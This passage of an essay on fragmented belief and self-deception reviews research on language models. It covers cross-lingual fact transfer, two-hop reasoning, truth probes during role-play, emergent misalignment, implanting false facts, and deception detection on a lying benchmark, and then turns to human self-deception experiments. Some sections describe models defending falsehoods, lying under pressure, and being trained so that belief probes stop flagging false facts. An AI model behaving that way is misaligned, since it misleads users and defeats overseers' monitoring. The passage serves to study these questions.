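
These experiments measured how well models predict text, which is only indirect evidence about particular facts. The artificial vocabularies also remove most of the clues that connect real languages, such as shared names and numerals. Howe and Wingate therefore proposed measuring how divided a model is on ordinary data by comparing three training runs. The first model learns from a single language or format, the second learns from two in the usual way, and the third learns from the same two with completely separate vocabularies. If the second model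 does as well as the first, it is sharing what it learns across the two languages or formats. If it does only as well as the third, it is sharing very little.

Howe and Wingate tried this on English and Chinese Wikipedia, with models of 87 million to 620 million parameters. The usual training gave results close to those with separate vocabularies, which suggests that small models share little between the two languages early in training. They could not draw conclusions about scale because the larger models had seen too little text.

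Their other comparison used facts about 15,000 invented people, such as birthplaces and employers, written both as short biographies and as questions with answers. A model trained only on the biographies correctly completed 83.8 per cent of the facts in them. A model trained on both formats in separate vocabularies completed 51.5 per cent, and one trained on both in a shared vocabulary completed 18.8 per cent. These last two models could still answer nearly all of the questions.

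When answering questions, the model with a shared vocabulary could thus produce thousands of facts that it couldn't produce when continuing a biography. The researchers set up this condition in advance, and it applied to the whole collection of facts. Calderon and colleagues found the reverse, as their models did better with encyclopaedic text than with questions. Neither format is easier in general, so we would need to know how a model was trained before we could predict which one will give access to a fact. Howe and Wingate's explanation is that the model had too little room for both formats and used most of it for the less ambiguous one. If so, the model failed on the biographies because it hadn't stored the facts in that format, although it had stored them in the other.

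### Counting what a model has read

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, combined artificial vocabularies with invented facts. They wrote 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted them into the training text of models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wording. They then fitted the equation

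accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B).

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much reading a fact in language B helps a model answer in language A, compared with reading it in A. It would be 100 per cent if both helped equally and zero if reading it in B didn't help.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9 per cent in the smaller model and 5.9 per cent in the larger one. At these rates, training on a fact 1,000 times in one language would help in the other about as much as training on it there 9 or 59 times. For two copies of English with separate vocabularies, the ratio was indistinguishable from zero in both models. These are clear integration failures because the researchers knew where the boundary was before they tested the models, and it applied to facts that had nothing else in common.

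Separate tokens seem to be a large part of the cause. When Gaber and colleagues made the two copies of English share half of each embedding, the ratio rose to 82.7 per cent. For real languages, they replaced each Arabic word with an English one but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, which raised the ratio to about 12.5 per cent at both model sizes. The same method raised the ratio for Russian from 1.9 to 23.3 per cent in the smaller model. When they shuffled the Arabic dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, the ratio was only 3 per cent. Most facts still failed to carry over between real languages, so separate tokens can't be the whole explanation.

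Copying the embeddings at the start worked less well for facts than for Howe and Wingate's predictions. Training moved matching embeddings apart, so the ratio between the two copies of English was 78.6 per cent. A model can therefore predict text efficiently in both versions and still keep some facts separate.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar division in an English model that was trained further on Persian text. The researchers first removed from the Persian text every mention of the people and things they would ask about. The model could use only a small fraction of its English knowledge in Persian, and did especially badly on facts about Persian subjects.

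These results don't necessarily conflict with the two thirds of facts that carried over in Goldman and colleagues' study. That study tested whether a model could eventually answer a question in another language, while Gaber and colleagues measured how much each reading helped. If a fact appears often enough in one language, even a small benefit from each reading might make it available in another. Commercial models are also larger, receive more training after reading the facts, and may have read some of them in both languages.

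### Combining two facts

A person may also have two beliefs available and never put them together, as Lewis did with the street and the railway. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models could combine facts they had learned separately. They fine-tuned four models on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

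The training data included 450 pairs of facts, each with a question that combined the two facts and its answer, so the models had a chance to learn how to combine facts. For 243 other pairs, the models could recall each fact separately and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The models did better than chance if both facts had appeared in the same training document. This resembles Bendaña and Mandelbaum's proposal that people store information by the place where they learned it, with the document as the place. But Balesni and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. A document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing trains a model to link Russ directly to Showing, so the model may not need to combine the two facts.

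A model could also sometimes combine facts it had learned separately. The researchers taught a model that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, which its original training had already covered, then asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly without writing out any steps. It could recall the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time, so it still failed to combine many facts that it could recall individually.

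The order in which a model stores facts may explain some failures to combine them, but not a total failure. A model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To answer the question about Russ immediately, it has to find his wife, Hay, in one layer and her birthplace in a later one. If her birthplace were stored in the earlier layer, the model would identify Hay too late to look it up. If facts were stored in random layers, though, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also forced a model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

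They suspect that the problem is how the model represents Hay. When a model learns about Russ's marriage, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, but to find her birthplace it needs "Hay" as the start of a question. The representation that works for one purpose may not work for the other. Evidence from inside models gives this some support. According to Balesni and colleagues, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that models often work out the intermediate answer but that later layers don't use it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with shortcuts that went straight to the answer.

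Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested this with questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34 per cent of the three-step questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance with four steps.

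Gemini 3 Pro succeeded partly because the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question. Without them, it answered only 46 per cent of the two-step questions. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or the elements, but they give the model more computation before it has to answer. We would expect this if models, like the people described in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, sometimes run out of time to combine stored information. Each fact is available on its own, so the failure isn't in storage or simple retrieval, and we don't need a boundary between fragments to explain it.

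### One store or two?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum could not tell whether people have one store or two, but researchers have made some progress on this question with small language models. If both vocabularies drew on a single store, adding the second should use little extra capacity. Howe and Wingate's models instead had less capacity for everything else, and this loss disappeared when the two vocabularies started with the same embeddings. That is good evidence that the models were storing much the same information twice.

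Gaber and colleagues examined the embeddings directly. In the model trained on two copies of English, the two sets of embeddings had similar overall structures, but matching words did not have matching positions. In models that shared facts between the copies, matching words did have matching positions. This again suggests two stores, though it is evidence about how the models represent words, not about where they store each fact.

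In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied the reversal curse using training methods that hide words in a sentence and make a model fill them in from the words on both sides. The models could then answer many reversed questions about facts they had seen in only one order, but they answered none if training never required them to predict the name that came first. The models' internal activations when recalling a fact in each direction were not much more alike than those for different facts. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between two different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models had probably learned two separate entries for each fact.

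If so, a model that answers in both directions may store the fact twice, even though its behaviour suggests a single record. But the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it might have missed a more complicated connection between the two directions. A model could also draw on the same stored fact in both directions without having similar activations when it answers. We would learn more by changing the fact in one direction, or in one language, and seeing whether the other answer changed too. Goldman and colleagues mention studies that edited facts this way, but consider the editing methods too imperfect to rely on.

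Access to a model's weights is therefore useful, but so far we have learned more from controlling its training. Gaber and colleagues chose which language a fact would appear in in the training data, so they could show that it failed to carry over to another. Nobody can do this for a person, and outsiders can't do it for GPT-5 or Gemini 3. For those models, we can say that many facts are easier to retrieve in some contexts than in others, but not whether the models store them once or several times.

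The difference between storage and access is also less sharp in language models. When a model has read a fact only in English, the fact may be somewhere in its weights, but in a form the model can't use to answer a question in Arabic. We could describe this as a failure to store the fact in Arabic or as a failure to retrieve it from English.

The models in these experiments are more like Lucille than Lewis, because they lack a fact in one context without believing its opposite there. Gaber and colleagues' method could produce a closer parallel to Lewis if researchers used it to teach a model in English that Cultramive sells bicycles and in Arabic that it sells boats. If so little carries over between the languages, the model should give a different answer in each, and correcting it in English should barely affect its Arabic answer.

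## Does a language model's sense of what is true change with its role or training?

A language model that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the Sun orbits the Earth when someone asks it to play Aristotle. This is closer to Lewis's case than a fact that fails to carry over from English to Arabic, because the model asserts opposite things in different settings. But an actor playing Aristotle would say the same thing without believing it. Like the listener who goes along with talk of a gold tooth, the model may be accepting the claim only for the length of the conversation.

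We have to watch what Sam does to find out whether he believes something or only accepts it. With a model, we can also use a truth probe, which multiplies each internal activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies a statement as true if the total is high enough. If the probe classifies a statement as false while the model asserts it, we may be tempted to say that the model has two beliefs, or that it knows the truth and is hiding it.

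### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they compared 120 false statements the character would have believed with 120 false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One statement Darwin would have believed was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

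They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they made it look as if the model had just asserted a false statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended it. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement, to see whether the model would reason from it.

Three of their methods changed the model's weights. Persona fine-tuning trained it on 300 answers written in the character's voice. Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, taught the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained the model on self-descriptions written as the character. The third method produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly much more widely. In this case, the researchers trained the model on bad medical advice, and it then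 gave harmful answers to 6 per cent of unrelated open-ended questions. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | Shift in probe score | False statements defended | False statements used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The persona fine-tuning figure (0.05) is the rise in the score of statements the character would have believed. The character training figure (0.124) is how much more such statements rose than statements the character would have rejected. The emergent misalignment figure (0.28) is the rise for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. The two percentages cover 13 kinds of false statement, including harmless ones like "Paris is the capital of Germany". The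 ranking also depends on the measure. On an uncalibrated scale, the gap between statements the character would have believed and those it would have rejected was larger after persona fine-tuning (0.93) than after character training (0.56).

We can explain the effects of persona fine-tuning without attributing a second belief to the model. The model stayed in character in 98.4 per cent of its answers about who it was, but it gave up most of the character's errors as soon as someone questioned them, often while still speaking as the character. It defended true statements that were accepted in the character's time much more often, in 64.9 per cent of cases. An actor who knew the truth would behave in much the same way if the audience asked serious questions.

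The model also seems to keep track of what a character would say separately from what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to identify which false statements a character would have endorsed. It was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and its weights were almost unrelated to those of the truth probe. Models can also separate the beliefs of people they read about from the facts. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), models read that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. They answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup itself. A model can keep track of Anna's mistake without sharing it, and it can say what Darwin would have said about the aether without having a fragment in which the aether exists.

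Character training is harder to explain as acting. The model defended about 62 per cent of the false statements its character would have believed but only 13.5 per cent of those its character would have rejected, so it wasn't simply defending every false statement. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect covered many topics at once, and the researchers chose the character in advance, as a fragmentation account requires. But during testing they normally gave the trained model a prompt describing the character. To show a boundary, they would have to remove the prompt and check whether the model's modern beliefs came back on all these topics together.

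### Can the probe predict what a model will do?

Mele objected that a skin response need not be a belief, and the same is true of a probe score. When a model asserts a statement that a probe classifies as false, we have another divergence to explain. If we say only that the model has "two beliefs", Norby's complaint applies, because we have merely redescribed the assertion and the probe score.

The probe would tell us more if it predicted behaviour we had not yet observed. Suppose a model asserts 100 statements equally firmly, and the probe classifies 50 as true and 50 as false. If the model later gives up the 50 classified as false under questioning and keeps the rest, the probe has detected something we couldn't have learned from the assertions.

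Sturgeon and colleagues tested 1,800 statements after persona fine-tuning. When challenged, the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. It defended about 7 per cent of statements one standard deviation below the average score and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation between score and defence was 0.21. It was still 0.15 when they instead used the change in each statement's score during training, so differences in how plausible the falsehoods sound don't fully explain the relationship.

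This is evidence that the probe measures something relevant to behaviour, but the relationship is weak. The model will probably give up even a statement with a high score. The scores also came from layer 30, where, according to Sturgeon and colleagues, a probe trained on plain text does no better than chance at separating true from false statements in chat format. The scores may therefore predict whether the model will stick to a statement by tracking something other than truth. The effect of character training doesn't depend on that layer, though. The shift was 0.201 at layer 56, where the probe does work in chat format.

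The probe was much less useful for predicting the misaligned model's behaviour. That model often defended false statements of every kind, including simple geography errors whose probe scores had hardly moved. Across the 13 kinds of statement, how far the scores had risen was not significantly related to how often the model defended the statements. It also defended false statements more often than true ones, 56 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent.

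These findings show two different gaps between activations and output. After persona fine-tuning, the model gives up claims that the probe classifies as false, which fits the idea that it was only playing a part, but after the training on medical advice, the model holds on to such claims and reasons from them. If we took the probe to reveal what the model really believed in both cases, we would wrongly predict how the misaligned model behaves.

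### Implanting a false fact

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted their tests of behaviour from *Believe It or Not* by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), who tried to make models believe false facts and measured how deeply the models believed them. Slocum and colleagues asked whether a model would use a false fact in related tasks and keep to it under pressure, and whether its activations resembled those for facts it had learned in the ordinary way.

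One of the researchers' false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should repeat it, use it when writing code for a smart oven, and even factor it into an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test the model under pressure, the researchers told it that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

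They compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B:

- They put the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
- They edited the particular weights that seemed to store the original fact.
- They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true.

Editing a model's weights often changed one consequence of a fact and left others unchanged. These are integration failures, but nobody had predicted where they would occur, so they can't be used to locate a boundary between fragments. Fine-tuning on documents was the most effective way to instill false facts. The models used most of these facts in distantly related tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. They held less firmly to false facts that contradicted basic science.

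The prompted models used the false fact in their work almost as readily as the fine-tuned models did, and the standard probe classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. But the prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. Someone who relied on the probe would have expected them to hold to it about as firmly as the fine-tuned models did.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe specifically to find the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts the model had already learned. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible of those implanted by fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the facts the probe detected.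 The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to how unusual a fact seemed. Two probes can therefore classify the same fact in opposite ways, and we need to know which one predicts the model's behaviour before we ask which one shows what it believes.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found another internal measure that didn't fully predict how a model would respond to pressure. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents describing up to 10,000 false facts and also stated each fact in a special field of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that field. The more facts they had used in training, the more often the model acted on a new one without mentioning its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent.

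To check for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger translated activations in the middle of the model into the words those activations made more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when it processed a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for a false fact than for a true one. But the trained model still gave in to a sceptical user more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt as its source, and caution that training against a measure of belief makes that measure less trustworthy.

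It is simpler to say that this model has learned to rely on the facts given in its prompt than to say that it has a different fragment for each fact the prompt might contain. A person with a perfectly unified mind who relied on an encyclopaedia would also believe different things depending on what it contained.

### Has the model lied or changed its mind?

On their MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues counted a model as lying if its answer under pressure contradicted the answer it gave when asked neutrally. This assumes that the model has the same belief in both cases. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this assumption can be wrong because a prompt may change what a model believes.

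Their main example is a prompt that tells Google's model Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it say anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or a much less plausible character, didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt really changes Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini is mistaken when it says it is Qwen, but not lying.

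Many of the MASK prompts had a different effect. In one, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its eyes steady, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues followed such prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always said again that it was Gemini. When they asked what job the prompt's writer probably had, it often guessed AI research.

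A contradiction between two contexts could therefore come from a lie, a performance or a change of belief. The evidence that Gemini changed its belief about whether it was Qwen is good but not decisive. "You are Qwen" could also be an instruction to keep up the act, while "pretend" implies that there is a truth the model can return to. Smith and colleagues suggest that the plausibility of a prompt matters. Plausibility might also explain why Slocum and colleagues' prompts, which they chose because they were convincing, made the probe reclassify false facts, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' instructions to play Darwin changed its readings much less.

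We would normally tell these explanations apart by looking at what someone does. Smith and colleagues point out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also does little but talk, so we can't easily check its words against its actions. Lynch's test of what people will risk on a belief is hard to apply to something with nothing obvious to lose. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as software agents, since their actions could contradict what they say.

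If a prompt changes a model's belief, a contradiction between two of its conversations is not evidence that its beliefs are fragmented. Schwarz's conditions for fragmented belief rule out cases where a change of belief explains the difference in behaviour. The model also hasn't failed to integrate information, since in the second conversation it has no access to information from the first. Sam, by contrast, still has everything his friend told him when he gets home. A closer parallel to Sam would be a model that contradicts itself within a single conversation, while everything it has said is still in its context.

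### When the probe reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a probe's readings from turn to turn in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions and calculated a margin for each, the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong answer −1, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

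When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, their first probe's readings reversed too. The probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate, which is usually the true one. They therefore trained a second probe on both normal and opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify the true answer in both.

The second probe also reversed in longer conversations. In one, a chatbot moved from describing the spiritual power of chakras to calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma this conversation as if Gemma had taken part in it. By the end, the probe favoured the wrong answers to questions about chakras but still favoured the right answers to general questions about science. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern. It answered 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none correctly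 after it, but it still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly.

The same reversal happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, though the researchers counted the claim that it has subjective experiences as false, which is debatable. In another experiment, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched back and forth as each side spoke. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even when they contained the same kind of claim.

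Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge has not fundamentally changed. The debate supports this, since few people change their minds every time their opponent speaks. But a fragmentationist could say that each side of the debate activates a different fragment. We know in advance that access depends on which side is speaking, and both sides have the same text in front of them. However, the questions about consciousness bear on one another, so a model speaking for the side that claims to be conscious can work out that side's answer to each question without a stored body of information. The case for fragments would be stronger if some unrelated fact also became available only when that side was speaking.

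The debate is a bigger problem for anyone who uses a probe to find out what a model believes apart from its role. If the probe's reading changes with the role, it can't be used to identify what stays the same across roles. Sturgeon and colleagues found that truth readings stayed largely the same while a model played Darwin, so we can't assume that roles always change the reading, or that they never do.

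Changing a model's activations doesn't settle the question either. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before an answer that separated questions whose true answer was yes from the rest. With no earlier conversation, pushing Gemma's activations in this direction made it say yes more often to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation, the same push made it say no more often. For questions about consciousness, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation.

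### What does a truth probe measure?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four criteria for counting something inside a model as a belief. It should generally distinguish truth from falsehood (accuracy), affect what the model does (use), fit together consistently across related statements (coherence), and work the same way across subjects (uniformity). *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested probes against all four. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied material found a direction that worked across subjects. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

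This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because a probe could be accurate by picking up information that the model never uses. But a probe that works across subjects may not work across roles. Lampinen and colleagues' probe kept working on general science questions throughout the chakra conversation but reversed on the questions about chakras. The results of their pushes also suggest that we need to test whether the model uses the information a probe picks up in each kind of context where we want to rely on the probe.

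The coherence criterion would also exclude the believers that fragmentation is supposed to describe if it were applied strictly to a whole mind. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were jointly inconsistent, but we would not conclude that he had no beliefs about the street. A fragmentationist would expect coherence within each access condition and a particular kind of incoherence between them. To look for that pattern, researchers would have to report coherence separately for each condition instead of averaging over all conditions.

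A probe that meets the criteria may still measure something other than belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might track how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it coheres with other statements. Lampinen and colleagues cite work arguing that models could come to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If so, a probe might measure how well a statement fits its surroundings. A false claim about chakras fits well in a conversation full of similar claims, which might be why the probe's readings reversed. But the science fiction stories also surrounded the model with false claims and had little effect, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

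To separate belief from likelihood, we could compare two false statements to which the model assigns equal probability as text but the probe gives different scores. If the model bets on the higher-scoring statement more often, uses it in calculations and maintains it under questioning, then the probe measures more than likelihood. We should also check whether the model's ordinary answers already predict these differences. Smolin and Wilder's method suits this check well. We could infer one number per statement from those answers, then add the probe's score as a second number and see whether it improves our predictions for new questions.

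Slocum and colleagues provide a good candidate for such a test. One of their models learned from invented documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law. This could be a case of two fragments, one for solving problems and one for criticising texts. It could also be a single, uncertain belief, since a request to find errors implies that the text contains some.

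If the probe classified the law as true during the first task and false during the second, that wouldn't decide between these explanations, because the model's confidence in a single doubtful belief could also rise and fall with the task. To distinguish them, the invented documents would have to include details that can't be inferred from the law, such as the name of the physicist who supposedly discovered it. Suppose the model could recall those details while solving problems but not while criticising texts that gave no hint of an error. If the probe's readings for some of the details also let us predict the model's answers about the rest, we would have evidence that a body of information guides the model in one kind of task and not in the other.

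## What would make a divided belief self-deception?

The man in Egan's example, who goes upstairs to check his email during a power cut, has a divided mind, but nobody would call him self-deceived. He presumably wants the computer to work, but that isn't why he forgets the power is out, and he corrects himself when the screen stays dark. Sam's two fragments would amount to self-deception only if the division between them arose or persisted because of what he wants.

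### Wishes and quarantines

One candidate for what is missing is the kind of wish Davidson describes, which causes a belief without being a reason for it. We can add such a wish to a fragmented mind without treating the fragments as agents. Sam's wish might affect which information comes to mind in which situations, just as being on a train affected which map Lewis used.

The wish could create the boundary, or preserve one that arose in some other way. Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, defends a view of the second kind. He argues that people deceive themselves if they believe something and intentionally omit to seek, recognise or appreciate the available evidence against it, ultimately because they want it to be true. Suppose a woman with a disease believes she is healthy because she tested negative on a test that often misses the disease the first time. At this point she is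 only misinformed. If she then avoids finding out how reliable the test is because she wants to be well, she is deceiving herself.

A fragmentationist can use this idea even if she agrees with Mele that the omission need not be intentional. On Gibson's approach, she no longer has to explain why Sam's mind would divide just where the truth would hurt. Minds may divide in many places by accident, and most of these divisions disappear as soon as the person considers the two bodies of information together. Sam's would last because he changes the subject whenever he is about to do that.

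Egan offers a different reason for a mind to stay divided. Some of our ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, and he argues that fragmentation can limit the damage. A belief confined to one fragment can't spread through the rest of the mind by inference, and it misdirects fewer of our actions. Egan also imagines a philosophy student who becomes convinced that nothing causes anything. She can't live by this conclusion, so it may be rational for her to let it guide what she says in seminars while her ordinary beliefs guide her at the billiard table.

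A quarantine can benefit people without their wanting either belief to be true, so it doesn't supply the missing motive. It also gives the wrong result for Sam, who formed his belief that Sally is faithful unreliably. A good quarantine would confine this belief to harmless occasions, such as dinners with friends, and let the evidence against her guide his serious decisions. That would limit the harm his self-deception does but wouldn't explain why he deceives himself.

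How harmful a mistake would be can also affect which assumption it is best to act on, whatever one wants to be true. Egan mentions an animal that does better to act as if a predator were nearby, even when the evidence suggests otherwise, because running from nothing is much less harmful than being eaten. The animal doesn't want there to be a predator. So an experimenter who changes how harmful a mistake would be may change people's behaviour without changing what they wish were true.

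### Why Don deceived himself only once

Wishes don't always bias us, and William Talbott argued in 1995 that this is a problem for anyone who explains self-deception without intentions. Mele presents the argument through Don, who decided that the referees had misunderstood the paper they rejected. Earlier, while revising the paper, Don had wanted it to be ready for publication. He had a backlog of other work, so he may have wanted this just as much as he later wanted the referees to be wrong. His evidence may also have been about equally good on both occasions. Yet he didn't persuade himself that the paper was ready, and he spent another week looking for objections and improving his prose.

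If a wish and middling evidence were enough to produce bias, Don should have been biased both times or neither time. Talbott would say that Don decided, without being aware of it, to deceive himself about the referees but not about whether the paper was ready.

Mele replies that if Don made this decision on one occasion and not on the other, something must have led him to do so. That cause may explain the bias directly, without any decision. Before submitting the paper, for instance, Don may have strongly wanted to avoid mistakenly believing it was ready. After the rejection, he may have cared much less whether he was wrong to blame the referees.

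A numerical example shows how this could work. Suppose Don stops examining a welcome claim once his confidence in it is above A/(A + R), where A is how much he minds accepting the claim if it is false and R is how much he minds rejecting it if it is true. Before submission, sending off a flawed paper seems four times as bad as doing an unnecessary week's work, so A is 4, R is 1, and he keeps checking until he is 80 per cent confident that the paper is sound. After the rejection, it would hurt to blame himself unfairly, so A is 1, R is 4, and he needs only 20 per cent confidence to stop. If a first look leaves him 60 per cent confident each time, he keeps working in the first case and puts the referees' comments away in the second, though another hour with them might have shown him that they were right.

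Mele's reply seems successful to me only if we can find out what Don minds before we see what he does.

Otherwise we could explain any pattern of bias by adjusting A and R afterwards.

Others defend a role for goals. Funkhouser and Barrett, whose view Roşu (2023) discusses in *Agency After the Fact*, describe a "robust" kind of self-deception in which people have a goal of misleading themselves, pursue it flexibly as circumstances change, and retain the truth or at least a serious doubt. Roşu answers that mental processes can follow a pattern that looks deliberate without having a goal, and that we ascribe the goal later to make sense of the pattern. This is a fair warning, but we can also ascribe influence to a wish after the fact, so we need evidence that Don's wish affected his conclusion, beyond the fact that he welcomed it.

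### Does fragmentation add anything?

Mele's reply needs only one belief about the referees. Don's wish affects how long he examines the evidence, and his confidence follows from that. Also attributing to him a fragment according to which the referees were right would not further explain why he was biased on one occasion and not the other.

Fragmentation would add something if Don could still use the information he was avoiding. Suppose he tells his colleagues that the referees misunderstood him, and bets them that another journal will accept the paper unchanged. The same month, he rewrites a lecture to avoid the mistake the referees found. Mele could say that Don suspects the referees are right and is taking an easy precaution. But suppose the referees' report also mentioned a useful new book, which has nothing to do with whether they were right. If Don can recall the book while preparing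 his lecture but not while defending his paper, he seems to gain and lose access to the report's contents as a whole.

We would still have to show that Don's wish caused the division. If it did, changing the wish should change where his beliefs are divided. Suppose he learns that he will get a better job if the referees were right, perhaps because a rival's work contains the same mistake. He should then be able to recall the report, including the book, while discussing the paper. If the division came only from forgetfulness, as with the man in the power cut, changing what he wanted to be true should make no difference.

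| | If a different answer becomes welcome | A neutral detail learned with the unwelcome news |
|---|---|---|
| Division without a motive | The boundary stays where it is | Available on only one side of the boundary |
| One biased belief | The person judges the evidence differently | Equally available in both settings |
| Motivated division | The boundary moves or disappears | Becomes available along with the news |

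Rewarding accuracy is a less specific test. If someone offered the man in the power cut £100 to say correctly whether his computer would start, he would probably stop and think, and the division in his beliefs would disappear too. Incentives make people think harder whether or not a wish has misled them. An experimenter should therefore also vary which answer people want to be true while keeping the reward for accuracy the same.

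### Changing what people want

Ditto and Lopez did something like this in a 1992 experiment that Gibson describes. They told people that a paper strip would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency associated with serious disease. The strip didn't change colour for anyone. Some people had learned that this meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were normal. Those with the bad news left the strip in the saliva significantly longer. They also dipped it again, put it directly in their mouths, shook it, wiped it and blew on it.

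The strip was the same in both groups, so the difference must have come from what it meant to them. This fits the account of Don, who also examined unwelcome conclusions more closely than welcome ones. But Gibson doesn't count the people who accepted the good news as self-deceived, since they were healthy and had no further evidence to find. The study also measured how much people checked, and checking more carefully for a serious disease can be sensible. The experiment doesn't show that anyone had information they couldn't use.

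Two other experiments that Gibson cites come closer to showing that motives affect access to information. Sanitioso and colleagues (1990) led people to believe that either introversion or extraversion was desirable, for example for success in business. People's memory searches were then biased toward evidence that they had the desirable trait. Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked people to estimate the probability that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness had said. People usually neglect how common green cabs are in this problem. When asked to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer, they used this information much more reliably and gave lower estimates when green cabs were rare.

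In both experiments, changing people's goals changed which information they used, which gives some support to the idea that motives shape the boundaries between fragments. But someone asked to think like a lawyer may not wish that the cab was blue, and the cab experiment concerned a single fact. People who remember being shy at parties may be retrieving memories one at a time, with "introvert" as the cue. To find a boundary, we would have to test whether they also remember neutral details of those parties better, such as what they ate.

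### Inflated test scores

The psychologist Zoë Chance and her colleagues studied people who had a reason to mislead themselves about their ability. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015), they gave one group a test with the answers available. This group could then look over a second test, without answers, and predict their scores before taking it. The group did the same for a third and fourth test. A control group took all four tests without answers.

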